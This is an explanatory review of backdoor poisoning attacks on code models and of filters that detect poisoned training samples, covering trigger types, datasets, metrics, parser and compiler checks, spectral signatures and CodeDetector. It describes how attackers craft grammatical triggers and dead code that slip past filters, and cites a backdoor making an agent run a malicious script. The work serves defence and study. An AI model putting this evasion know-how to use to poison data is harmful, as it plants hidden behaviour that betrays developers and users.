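# Detecting poisoned samples in code-model training data with trigger search, syntax trees and compiler checks

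## What is a poisoned code dataset, and what must a filter do?

A code model is a neural network that takes program text as input and performs a task such as checking a function for security flaws, repairing it or summarizing it in plain English. It learns to do this from a training set of samples, each of which pairs a piece of code with the answer the model should give. Developers collect much of this data from public sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish, so someone can slip altered samples into the training set and influence the model without having access to it. Researchers call this data poisoning. If the altered samples teach the model to misbehave only when a particular pattern appears, the result is a backdoor.

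One family of defences cleans the dataset before training. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such filter, CodeDetector, and an attack toolkit, CodePoisoner. In *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extended their earlier filter, KillBadCode, into DetBadCode, which adds checks on program structure. All three filters search for tokens that look like an attacker's pattern and delete samples that contain them.

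### How one added line changes the answer

One task for code models is defect detection, which means deciding whether a function is vulnerable. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) defines a sample for this task as a function paired with a label, which is 1 if the function is vulnerable and 0 if it isn't. A model trained on thousands of these pairs learns which features of code go with which label.

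To poison a sample, the attacker makes two edits. The first adds a trigger to the code. The second replaces the true label with the target output, the answer that the attacker wants the model to give later. In the example that Li and colleagues use, a function called `getConnection` opens a connection with SSLv2, an old and insecure encryption protocol. A clean model labels it "defective", and so does a poisoned model. Then the attacker inserts one line:

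```
int ret_val_ = 1726
```

The poisoned model now labels the function "non-defective". The insecure call is still there, and the new variable does nothing. (Li and colleagues print this C-style declaration inside a function that looks like Python, where it would be a syntax error. It's only an illustration. Their actual defect-detection data is in C, where the line is legal once it ends in a semicolon.)

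The model learns the trigger through ordinary training, which adjusts it to reduce its errors. In the poisoned samples, the added line predicts the label perfectly, while the rest of the code suggests a different label. Almost no clean sample contains the line, so the rest of the dataset does little to weaken the association. Attackers therefore favour rare patterns, whether the trigger is a variable name, a dead statement or a new snippet that a language model writes for each sample.

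Testing a model on normal inputs doesn't reveal that its training data was poisoned. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 1% of a defect-detection dataset in five ways and trained CodeBERT, a widely used code model, on each version. The poisoned models averaged 61.90% accuracy on normal inputs, against 63.50% for a model trained on clean data. But when the trigger was present, they gave the target output 99.24% of the time.

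### Text, tokens and tree

A filter can examine the same code in several forms. Here is a three-line C function as text:

```
int add(int a, int b) {
    return a + b;
}
```

As tokens, the smallest meaningful units, it is a flat sequence of sixteen items:

```
int  add  (  int  a  ,  int  b  )  {  return  a  +  b  ;  }
```

Language models often use a finer division that cuts long names into pieces, so a name like `ret_val_` may become several tokens. An abstract syntax tree, or AST, shows how the parts fit together:

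```
function definition
├── return type: int
├── name: add
├── parameters
│   ├── int a
│   └── int b
└── body
    └── return statement
        └── expression: +
            ├── identifier: a
            └── identifier: b
```

A program called a parser builds this tree. If the text breaks the language's grammar, the parser can't build a valid tree and reports a syntax error. A compiler also parses the text first, then checks that every name has a declaration, that types match and that imported files exist. A few small edits to `add` show the difference.

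| Edit | Parser | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the semicolon | Rejects | Rejects |
| Change `a + b` to `a + c` | Accepts | Rejects, because nothing declares `c` |
| Insert `int ret_val_ = 1726;` before `return` | Accepts | Accepts, perhaps with a warning about an unused variable |

The trigger in the last row adds a second branch to the function body and is otherwise unremarkable. The trigger and the false label together make the sample poisoned, and neither tool examines the label.

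Papers on poisoning don't always distinguish parsers from compilers. Li and colleagues call one baseline "Compiler", but it runs tree-sitter, which is a parser. They also use tree-sitter to measure whether their poisoned samples are "compilable", so in their results the word means only that the code parses.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

The papers agree on most of the threat model, which describes what the attacker can do and wants. The attacker can alter a small part of the training data (Li and colleagues assume less than 3%) but cannot control the training process or the finished model. The attacker wants the trigger to work reliably, the altered samples to survive inspection by people and compilers, and the model's normal performance to stay intact so that nobody becomes suspicious. Li and colleagues allow the trigger to change what the program does, because nobody runs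 the code in a training set.

The defender has a dataset that may contain poisoned samples, and knows neither the trigger nor the poisoning rate. The defender aims to remove as many poisoned samples as possible while losing few clean ones. Yuan and colleagues also assume the defender has a few samples in the same programming language that are known to be clean.

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways an attacker can get poisoned code into a dataset. The attacker can submit altered functions to a popular project as a proposed change, or publish a new project and buy fake accounts to inflate its popularity. The attacker can also redistribute a poisoned copy of an entire dataset, but Wang and colleagues consider this less practical because most developers get their datasets from a few well-known institutions.

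The route by which poisoned samples enter a dataset matters more for some tasks than the shared threat model suggests. In a dataset of functions and their documentation, the person who publishes the code also writes the documentation, and so controls both halves of the sample. An attacker who only publishes code can't choose its defect label, however. Zhou and colleagues labelled their data by hand, which took about 600 working hours. To flip a label, the attacker would have to tamper with the dataset or mislead the people who label it. Yuan and colleagues cover this case by allowing for a malicious data curator.

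### Where filtering fits among the defences

The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) sorts defences by when they act. Filters like CodeDetector act before training, and the literature calls them "pre-training defences". The name does not refer to "pretraining", the first and largest stage in building a language model. Defences during training change the learning procedure so that poisoned samples have less effect. After training, a developer can try to repair the model, for example by making it unlearn the backdoor, or leave it unchanged and screen each input for triggers.

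Filtering prevents the backdoor from forming if the filter finds enough of the poisoned samples. But it requires the training data, which a company that downloads somebody else's finished model usually doesn't have. That company has to rely on repair or screening instead.

A code model trained on clean data can still show trigger-like behaviour. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for such behaviour in normally trained code models across 44 scenarios and found that it was common. They trace part of it to bias in the data, where some innocent variable names happen to occur mostly under one label and the model learns to rely on them. A filter that looks for tokens strongly associated with one label may therefore flag samples that no attacker has altered.

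### The four datasets

Most of the experiments on filtering use four public datasets, all of which also appear in the benchmark collection CodeXGLUE (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The sizes below are for the training sets that Yuan and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Task | Language | Training samples | Attacker's target output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Defect detection: is this function vulnerable? | C | 21,854 | "Non-defective" |
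| BigCloneBench | Clone detection: do these two pieces of code do the same thing? | Java | 90,102 | "Non-clone" |
| CodeSearchNet | Code search: which function matches this query? | Python | 251,820 | A high rank for triggered code when the query contains "file" |
| Bugs2Fix | Code repair: write a corrected version of this function | Java | 46,680 | A malicious program that calls `System.exit(2333)` |

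Two of these are much smaller than the collections they come from. The poisoning studies use about a tenth of the 901,028 BigCloneBench training pairs in CodeXGLUE. The corpus behind *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019) has about 2 million datapoints, and the Python training set contains only the Python functions that remained after cleaning. That cleaning already included a parser check, in which Lu and colleagues dropped every function they couldn't turn into an AST. Devign has the narrowest origin of the four, since its public version contains functions from only two projects, the emulator QEMU and the video library FFmpeg.

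Yuan and colleagues poison 1% of the training samples in their main tests, or about 219 samples in Devign and about 2,518 in CodeSearchNet.

### How to score a filter

Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 samples, of which 100 are poisoned, and that a filter produces these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged for removal | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |

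Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the filter flags, in this example 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags, here 297 out of 9,900, or 3%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 90 out of 387, or about 23%. Precision depends on both the filter and the proportion of poisoned samples in the dataset, so a filter with a low FPR can still have low precision, as this one does. Li and colleagues report precision and recall for CodeDetector, while Yuan and colleagues mainly use recall and FPR.

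The attack success rate (ASR) can't be read off this table, because it measures a model. To find it, researchers train a model on the data, add the trigger to test inputs and count how often the target output appears. Li and colleagues count only the inputs that the model didn't already assign to the target before the trigger was there:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{inputs that switch to the target output when the trigger is added}}{\text{inputs with a different output before the trigger is added}}$$

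Yuan and colleagues describe the attack success rate (ASR) more simply, as the proportion of triggered inputs that get the target output. An ASR above zero doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, since a model can give the target output by mistake. On Devign, their models trained on clean data had an average ASR of 30.82%, so a successful defence there should bring the ASR down to about 31%, not to zero. On Bugs2Fix the clean figure was 0%, because no clean model produces the attacker's program by accident. Code search has no single label to flip, so they measure how far the trigger moves a piece of code up the search results.

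### How few poisoned samples are enough

Even with a recall of 90%, the ten missed samples in the table could be enough for an attack to succeed. Wang and colleagues ran experiments at almost exactly this scale, fine-tuning three code models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) to summarise Java functions, using 10,000 samples and three kinds of trigger. One poisoned sample had no effect, but ten gave an ASR above 80% in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger.

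These conditions favoured the attacker because the models updated after every sample, so each poisoned sample had its own update. When Wang and colleagues grouped 32 samples into each update, the average ASR with ten poisoned samples fell from above 80% to below 5%.

They also tested how well 20 poisoned samples work in larger datasets. They chose 20 because half of the projects in the Java part of CodeSearchNet contribute at least that many functions, so a single compromised project could supply them. With 300,000 training samples and a fixed line of dead code as the trigger, the ASR was 82.9% on CodeT5, 61.1% on CodeT5+ and zero on PLBART. The paper's headline figure is 20 poisoned samples in 454,451, but the best attack at that size reached an ASR of only 14.1%, and the others stayed below 3%. Results also varied erratically between runs. One trigger's ASR on CodeT5 was about 10% with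 250,000 samples and 51.8% with 300,000, whereas it would have fallen if dilution were all that mattered.

Wang and colleagues find that, for code models, both the number of poisoned samples and their share of the dataset matter. Poisoning 0.01% of the samples had no effect in a dataset of 10,000, where that is one sample, but worked in a dataset of 200,000, where it is twenty.

Evidence from general language models suggests more strongly that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100, but with 250 every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even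 though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that most resembles how a dataset like Devign is used.

Teaching a model to output gibberish is easy, but a backdoor more useful to an attacker seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model that operates a computer's command line download and run an attacker's script. They put 2,500 poisoned documents into a corpus of 100 billion tokens, then gave the model several rounds of clean training. The backdoor survived only weakly. Given 32 attempts per prompt, the model issued the malicious command at least once on 1.4% of triggered prompts, and never on the same tasks without the trigger.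 This result comes from a single run with one 4-billion-parameter model. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus and a different trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, it did so on 92.7% of triggered prompts.

None of these studies gives a number of poisoned samples that is safe to leave in a code dataset. That number depends on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know, and on the model, the target output and the training settings. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

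## How much can a parser or compiler catch on its own?

The simplest program-level defence is to parse every sample and delete any that break the programming language's grammar. The defender doesn't need to train a model or guess what the trigger looks like. This check works well against triggers that attackers borrow from natural-language text, but it misses every trigger that follows the grammar.

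### What a grammar check caught

In 2022, Li and colleagues built five poisoned datasets, each with 2% of its samples poisoned by a different method, and used the parser tree-sitter to flag samples that didn't parse. In one dataset, the trigger was `cf`, a meaningless word from earlier attacks on models of ordinary text, inserted at a random position in the sample. A stray `cf` leaves an English sentence readable, but it can break the syntax of code, as in `return a cf + b;`, which isn't valid C.

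The parser flagged every `cf` sample and no clean ones, so its precision and recall were both 100%. In the other four datasets, where the triggers came from CodePoisoner, it flagged none of the poisoned samples. In a separate count of 2,500 poisoned samples, 500 for each method, none of the `cf` samples parsed and all of the CodePoisoner samples did.

Catching `cf` with a parser is still useful, because the attack works if nobody parses the data. Across the six models that Li and colleagues poisoned with it, the attack success rate ranged from 72% to 99%. Just under 3% of clean samples also contained `cf`. A parser keeps these samples because the token is in a legal position, whereas a filter that deleted every sample containing `cf` would lose them.

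But a trigger inserted at a random position can still leave code that parses. For example, inserting `cf` between the parentheses of `close()` gives `close(cf)`. None of the 500 samples in the count had a trigger in such a place, but the method could put one there.

### Triggers that follow the grammar

In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) held that a trigger should neither change what the program does nor break its syntax. Li and colleagues later required only that the syntax stay valid, a condition that several kinds of trigger meet.

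| Kind of trigger | Example | Name in later results |
|---|---|---|
| New name for a variable or method | A method is now called `testo_init` | CodePoisoner (Variable) |
| Extra piece on an existing name | `get_credential` becomes `get_credential_rb` | BadCode (Fixed) or BadCode (Mixed) |
| Expression in place of a constant | `20` becomes `(4+6)*2` | None |
| The same dead code in every sample | `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");` | BNC (Fixed) |
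| Dead code that varies between samples | `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");` | BNC (Grammar) |
| Snippet that a language model writes to fit the sample | `mDbHelper.createAccount();` | None |

Dead code never runs or produces a result that nothing uses. An attacker can use a small set of rules to generate a different piece of dead code for each poisoned sample, such as an `if` or `while` with a condition that can't be true. Two poisoned samples may then have no complete line in common. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi expected this variation to make the backdoor harder to implant, but found that varied dead code worked almost as well as a fixed piece.

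The names in the last column refer to three published sets of attacks. Later papers call Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's dead-code triggers BNC. BadCode comes from *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), and CodePoisoner is Li and colleagues' toolkit. Sun, Chen and colleagues chose five attacks from these sets for *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), which introduced KillBadCode, and Yuan and colleagues reused them for DetBadCode. BadCode (Fixed) adds the same token, such as `rb`, to a name in every poisoned sample. BadCode (Mixed) uses one of five tokens each time: `rb`, `xt`, `il`, `ite` or `wb`.

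Sun and colleagues left out most of CodePoisoner. They excluded its constant replacement because some code contains no constants, and its dead code because it resembles BNC (Fixed). They also excluded the language-model snippets, saying that a person has to review them before use. Li and colleagues describe no such review, only repeated sampling from the model until the snippet fits. An average over the five attacks therefore doesn't cover triggers that a language model writes for each sample. Yuan and colleagues tested those separately, on one dataset.

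All of these triggers leave a valid syntax tree. A new name changes the text of some leaves but not the shape of the tree. An expression replaces one leaf with a small branch, while dead code and generated snippets add a whole statement. A parser accepts all of these as ordinary code, since programmers make the same changes every day.

Even the odder triggers have counterparts in ordinary code. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a technical report from ByteDance on training code models, includes a Python script that prints a description of the temperature. Its first test is `if temp < 0 and temp > 1`. No number is both below 0 and above 1, so the line under it, `print("Freezing")`, never runs. This is a programmer's mistake, but like a BNC trigger, it consists of an impossible condition followed by a print statement. A rule that deleted samples containing dead code would delete this one too.

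Compilers look for dead code when they optimize a program, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that compilers' analyses are too simple to recognise many conditions that are never true.

### What a compiler would add

Li and colleagues' "compilable" samples had passed only a parser. A real compiler is stricter, but it needs more than the sample. Sun and colleagues use a C function like this one in an example:

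```
static uint8_t *buffer_end(Buffer *buffer) {
    return buffer->buffer + buffer->offset;
}
```

The function is grammatical, so a parser accepts it. A C compiler given only these three lines rejects them because `uint8_t` and `Buffer` are defined in other files. If an attacker adds dead code to the function, the compiler still reports the missing definitions, so a failed compile doesn't distinguish the poisoned version from the clean one.

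A compiler would reject many clean samples for reasons unrelated to poisoning, because datasets such as Devign and BigCloneBench consist of functions cut out of larger projects. For example, Li and colleagues illustrate clone detection with a Java method called `copyFile`. To compile it, the defender has to put it inside a class and import `File`, `InputStream` and the other library types it uses.

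If the defender can recover the whole project, the compiler becomes more useful, and some published triggers would probably fail. To explain why CodeDetector struggles with long triggers, Sun and colleagues insert this one into Java methods:

```
if (Math.sin(0.52) == -28) throw new Exception("alert")
```

With a semicolon at the end, the line parses anywhere a statement can go. But Java requires a method to catch an exception of this type or declare that it may throw one, and the compiler enforces the rule even though the line never runs. Many methods do neither, so the line would stop them from compiling. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues insert `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");` into C functions from Devign. The standard C library has `printf` but not `print`, so the build would fail unless the project defined its own `print`.

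Snippets from a language model are vulnerable in the same way. The call `mDbHelper.createAccount();` compiles only if something declares `mDbHelper` and its class has a `createAccount` method. A model that sees only part of one function can easily invent a method. A real compiler with access to the rest of the project would therefore probably accept fewer CodePoisoner samples than the 100% that Li and colleagues report.

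The compiler's advantage over the parser is unlikely to last against a careful attacker. Someone who publishes a complete project can build it before uploading it and fix whatever the compiler rejects. The trigger will then pass the compiler check every time, just as a grammatical trigger passes the parser.

Some data pipelines for code models mix the two kinds of check. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) describes a system that generates training samples in several languages and runs each sample through a checker for its language. Four of these checkers show how much the standard varies from language to language.

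| Language | Checker | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `ast` | Grammar |
| JavaScript | `acorn` | Grammar |
| Java | `javac` | Grammar, names, types and imports |
| C++ | `clang -fsyntax-only` | Grammar, names, types and included files |

The name of the `clang` option is misleading, since the option skips only the last stage, in which the compiler generates machine code. These differences between tools matter little in *CodeForge-MA*, because its generator has already compiled and tested the samples. If a defender ran the same checks on functions from GitHub, a missing import would make a Java method fail but not a Python function, so the rejection rates would mostly reflect the choice of tool.

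### How much clean code fails to parse

Li and colleagues' grammar check rejected no clean samples because all the clean samples in their data parsed. Benchmark datasets are unusually tidy. The CodeXGLUE version of CodeSearchNet, for example, contains only functions that parse.

Code straight from public repositories is messier. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) started with about 41 million Python samples from The Stack v2, a large collection of public code. They discarded the 9.7% that failed Python's built-in `compile()` function, which left about 37 million. This is close to a parser check, because `compile()` translates Python into an internal format without looking up imports or checking that names exist. A check that did those things would have removed more samples.

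Some of the rejected samples may have been valid in an earlier version of Python. Fujii and colleagues tested against the grammar of Python 3.10, which rejects `print "hello"`, a normal statement in Python 2. A defender who wants to keep old code has to parse it with the grammar of the version it was written for.

How much a parser catches also depends on how strict it is. Tree-sitter's developers built it partly for text editors, where code is incomplete most of the time, and Tree-sitter's *Introduction* lists useful results "even in the presence of syntax errors" among its aims. It therefore returns a tree even for broken code, with the errors marked inside it. A related library, tree-sitter-graph, sorts these errors into missing syntax and unexpected syntax. To use tree-sitter as a filter, the defender has to search each tree for errors and decide whether a single error is enough to delete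 the sample.

The figure from Fujii and colleagues lets us estimate how the grammar check would perform on raw code. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 samples, of which 100 contain a stray `cf`, and 9.7% of the 9,900 clean samples don't parse. The check flags all 100 poisoned samples and about 960 clean ones. Its recall is still 100%, but its precision falls from 100% to about 9%.

Losing those 960 samples may do no harm. Fujii and colleagues trained models on the data before and after the syntax filter, and those trained on the filtered data did better on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. Developers who care only about quality therefore have a reason to run the check. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a pipeline that rejects invalid syntax with a different parser for each of several languages. The *Seed-Coder* pipeline removes duplicates, then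 discards files with syntax errors. Together the two steps cut the volume of its raw data by about 98%, a figure that includes the duplicates. Pipelines like these would usually remove a trigger such as `cf` even if nobody was looking for poison.

Stricter checks discard much more data. After the syntax filter, Fujii and colleagues ran pylint, a tool that scores Python code for errors and poor style, and dropped samples that scored below 7 out of 10. They also lowered the scores of samples with overly long comments. This step removed 34.3% of the remaining samples, leaving 24.1 million of the original 41 million. Pylint warns about unused variables, which can serve as triggers, but plenty of clean code has them too.

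Code can parse and even score well for style without being complete enough to compile and run. Many samples that passed both filters still depended on missing code. Fujii and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the samples to stand alone, which included resolving their dependencies.

### What a passing sample tells the defender

A sample that parses isn't any more likely to be clean than it was before the check, if the attacker uses grammatical triggers. Bayes' rule gives the change in the odds that a sample is poisoned once the defender knows that it parses:

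$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{parses} \mid \text{poisoned})}{P(\text{parses} \mid \text{clean})}$$

In Li and colleagues' data, every clean sample and every CodePoisoner sample parsed, so passing the grammar check doesn't change the odds that a sample is poisoned. In raw code, passing raises those odds slightly, because some clean samples fail while the attacker makes sure that the poisoned ones pass. With the 9.7% loss from Fujii and colleagues, the odds are multiplied by 1/0.903, or about 1.11. A dataset that was 1% poisoned before the check is then about 1.1% poisoned after it. If the poisoned samples also get past the pylint filter, the poisoning rate rises to about 1.7%, although the number of poisoned samples hasn't changed.

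Removing duplicates, another routine cleaning step, could affect grammatical triggers. The pipeline in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* finds duplicates by comparing syntax trees after anonymizing identifiers and replacing constants. If an attacker copies a function already in the dataset and changes only a name, the two trees become identical and the pipeline can treat the functions as duplicates. It would then keep one copy, but the trees don't show which one is clean. The comparison would probably miss dead code, which adds a branch to the tree, and expressions such as `(4+6)*2`, which have a different tree shape from the constant they replace.

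## What can a model trained on the suspect data reveal?

A parser does not reject a trigger that is grammatical code. But a model trained on poisoned samples learns to associate the trigger strongly with the target output, and several defences use this association to find the samples. The defender trains a model on the suspect dataset and inspects it to identify which samples introduced the backdoor. The defender then deletes those samples, discards the model and trains a new one on the remaining data.

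The extra training makes this much slower than parsing. Yuan and colleagues needed 33 minutes to train CodeBERT on the poisoned Devign data and more than 24 hours on Bugs2Fix.

### Comparing samples inside the model

Before a neural network gives its answer, it converts the sample into a vector, a long list of numbers. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods first used on image classifiers, compare these vectors. Both assume that the model assigns the target label to poisoned samples for a different reason than to clean ones. It labels a clean function "non-defective" because of its code and a poisoned one because of the trigger, so their vectors may differ.

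For each label, activation clustering uses the k-means algorithm to split the vectors of that label's samples into two groups. The algorithm places two centre points, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If one group is smaller than a set threshold, the defender treats every sample in it as poisoned.

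Spectral signatures give every sample an outlier score instead. Let $R(x_j)$ be the vector for sample $x_j$, and $\hat{R}$ the average vector for all samples with the same label. The method subtracts the average from each vector and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. It then computes the matrix's top right singular vector, $v$, which is the direction in which the samples differ most from their average. The score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

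$$\tau_j = \big((R(x_j) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose the vectors have two components and $v = (1, 0)$. A sample that differs from the average by $(4, 1)$ scores 16, while one that differs by $(0.5, 3)$ scores 0.25, because only the first component counts. In the original version, the defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples and removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores. This works if the trigger causes most of the variation within the label. If ordinary differences between functions cause more of it, $v$ points in another direction and the method removes unusual clean samples.

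Neither method did well on code when Yuan and colleagues tested them at a 1% poisoning rate. The table gives averages over their five attacks.

| Dataset | Activation clustering: recall | FPR | Spectral signatures: recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 27% | 26% | 26% | 13% |
| BigCloneBench | 23% | 34% | 1% | 3% |
| CodeSearchNet | 17% | 27% | 7% | 9% |
| Bugs2Fix | 55% | 31% | 1% | 3% |

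A filter that flagged samples at random would have a recall about equal to its false positive rate. By that standard, activation clustering was no better than chance on Devign and worse than chance on BigCloneBench and CodeSearchNet. Its average on Bugs2Fix comes mostly from two attacks, where it found about 99% of the poisoned samples but also flagged about 30% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures did better than chance only on Devign.

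### Tuning spectral signatures

Some of this weakness may come from poor settings. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted spectral signatures to code by using the top ten singular vectors instead of one, and later studies mostly used the same number. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried 28 configurations, varying the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50, taking the sample vectors from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removing either 10% or 15% of the dataset.

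Le and colleagues ran each configuration at three poisoning rates against fixed triggers, grammatical triggers (varied dead code) and adaptive triggers. The adaptive triggers come from an attack called AFRAIDOOR and depend on the code around them. The model's task was to summarise Python functions, and the attack's target output was a false statement that the function loads from the disk safely. After each filtering run, they retrained the model and measured the attack success rate (ASR).

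| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR with the usual settings | ASR with the best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the usual settings already brought the ASR to zero for all three triggers. That is far better than Yuan and colleagues' recall figures suggest, but the two studies used different tasks and settings. Le and colleagues count six of the nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate as improved by tuning, although the ASR fell in only five.

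A defender couldn't easily repeat the tuning, because Le and colleagues found the best settings by measuring the ASR, which requires the real trigger. The best number of singular vectors also depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know. At a 1% rate, configurations with ten or more vectors had an average ASR of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for those with fewer. At 5%, configurations with fewer vectors did slightly better. Removing a fixed 10% of the data when only 1% is poisoned also means that at least nine in ten of the deleted samples are clean.

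With 1% of the data poisoned, the tuned settings lowered the ASR on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, from 100% to 50% for grammatical triggers and from 25% to 12.5% for adaptive ones. The ASR stayed at 100% for fixed triggers.

Le and colleagues also found that recall was a poor guide to whether the attack still worked after filtering. Across all their experiments, recall had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the success of the defence, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.76 for the share of kept samples that were clean. Recall alone doesn't show how many poisoned samples remain. At 90% recall, a dataset that was 10% poisoned keeps ten times as many as one of the same size that was 1% poisoned.

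### CodeDetector

CodeDetector looks for the trigger itself. Li and colleagues reasoned that a trigger strongly influences the model's predictions and makes them wrong, so CodeDetector tests for these two properties in turn.

1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect dataset.
2. Score every token in every training sample by its influence on the model's prediction. Normalise the scores within each sample and keep the tokens that score above 0.5 as "important".
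3. Measure the model's performance on a test set. Call this $p$.
4. Insert one important token into every test sample and measure the performance again. Call this $p_i$. Repeat for each important token.
5. Flag a token as a trigger if $(p - p_i)/p$ is at least $t$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.3.
6. Delete every training sample that contains a flagged token. If no token reaches the threshold, treat the dataset as clean.

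The scores in step 2 come from integrated gradients, a method for explaining a model's predictions. It compares the real input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a blank input, and tracks the model's output $F$ as the input changes gradually from the baseline to the real one. The score for component $i$ of the input is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

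Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The derivative measures how much the output responds to a small change in component $i$, and the integral averages that response over the path. A token enters the model as a vector with many components, so its score is the sum of the component scores.

Averaging over the path matters because the model may already give its answer a probability near 1 at the real input. A small change to the trigger would then barely affect the output, even though the trigger caused the prediction. The token scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so they divide the total change in the output among the tokens.

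A high score alone doesn't make a token suspicious. For example, a model that detects defects should give weight to `strcpy`, a C function that often causes memory errors. Steps 3 to 5 are meant to separate useful tokens from harmful ones.

Suppose that a poisoned clone-detection model has an F1 score of 0.98 on the test set. F1 combines precision and recall on the pairs that really are clones, and it is 0 if the model finds none of them. Two tokens have passed step 2: `buffer`, and `testo` from the trigger `testo_init`. (The F1 scores in this example are invented.)

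| Inserted token | F1 after insertion | $(p - p_i)/p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `buffer` | 0.96 | 0.02 | Below 0.3, so not flagged |
| `testo` | 0.15 | 0.85 | Above 0.3, so flagged |

When every test sample contains `testo`, the model labels most clones "non-clone" and its F1 drops sharply. CodeDetector therefore deletes every training sample that contains `testo`.

The same threshold is much harder to reach in defect detection. CodeBERT's accuracy on Devign is only about 63%, so it would have to fall to 44% for a token to count as a trigger. A trigger that works every time makes the model label every function "non-defective". That label is correct for about 54% of the functions in Devign, so accuracy would fall only to that level, a relative drop of 0.14. With accuracy as the measure and a threshold of 0.3, CodeDetector should miss even a perfect single-token trigger on this dataset.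 Li and colleagues chose 0.3 after trying values from 0.1 to 0.5, and don't report detection results for each task separately.

With 2% of the samples poisoned, CodeDetector found all the poisoned samples for four kinds of trigger: `cf`, new names, expressions in place of constants, and dead code. When a language model wrote a different snippet for each sample, it found only 40.8% of the poisoned samples. CodeDetector flagged only a few tokens that the language model used often, and missed the poisoned samples that didn't contain them.

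CodeDetector can find poisoned samples from only part of the trigger. When the trigger was `int testo_init = 0`, it flagged `testo` and `init`, which was enough to find every poisoned sample. It can also find a trigger that looks like ordinary code. In one poisoned sample, the trigger was the method name `ParseFunction`. A filter for unnatural words gave this name a low score, but integrated gradients gave it a high score because the model's prediction depended on it.

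### A failed replication

Sun and colleagues rebuilt CodeDetector from its published description to compare it with KillBadCode, which looks for unnatural tokens instead of training on the suspect data. They found that their version of CodeDetector performed badly.

Their explanation is that CodeDetector inserts one token at a time, while some triggers work only as a whole. To show this, they poisoned a clone-detection dataset with the dead code `if (Math.sin(0.52) == -28) throw new Exception("alert")` and trained CodeBERT on it. The model's F1 was 98.22% on clean test data and 0% with the whole trigger inserted. They then inserted the trigger's tokens separately. The most harmful was `sin`, which lowered F1 only to 97.19%:

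$$\frac{98.22 - 97.19}{98.22} \approx 0.01$$

The value for `sin` is far below the threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would catch it, but `sin` also appears in ordinary Java code that does trigonometry. Sun and colleagues tried other thresholds on several tasks and still got poor results on complex triggers.

Some of Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this experiment. Several of their triggers contain an unusual name, such as `testo_init` or `ret_val_`, and one rare piece of that name may be enough to activate the backdoor, whereas the dead code in the experiment consists entirely of common tokens. Their result for expressions used in place of constants, such as `(4+6)*2`, is harder to reconcile with the experiment. That expression also consists of common tokens, yet they report 100% recall for this kind of trigger.

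The published method can also be implemented in different ways. Li and colleagues don't specify how they normalise the scores in step 2. Dividing each score by the highest in the sample guarantees at least one important token per sample. Scaling positive scores to add up to 1 allows at most one above 0.5, and a long trigger whose influence is spread across many tokens might have none. They also don't specify where to insert the token in each test sample. In their description of the method, one flagged token is enough to mark a sample as poisoned, but their `testo_init` example refers to samples that contain both `testo` and `init`.

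Sun and colleagues left their figures for CodeDetector out of the KillBadCode paper because its original authors hadn't verified them. Yuan and colleagues repeat this decision in the DetBadCode paper but later summarize the results, reporting that CodeDetector's recall was 0% for defect detection, clone detection and code search, and between 0% and 3.33% for code repair.

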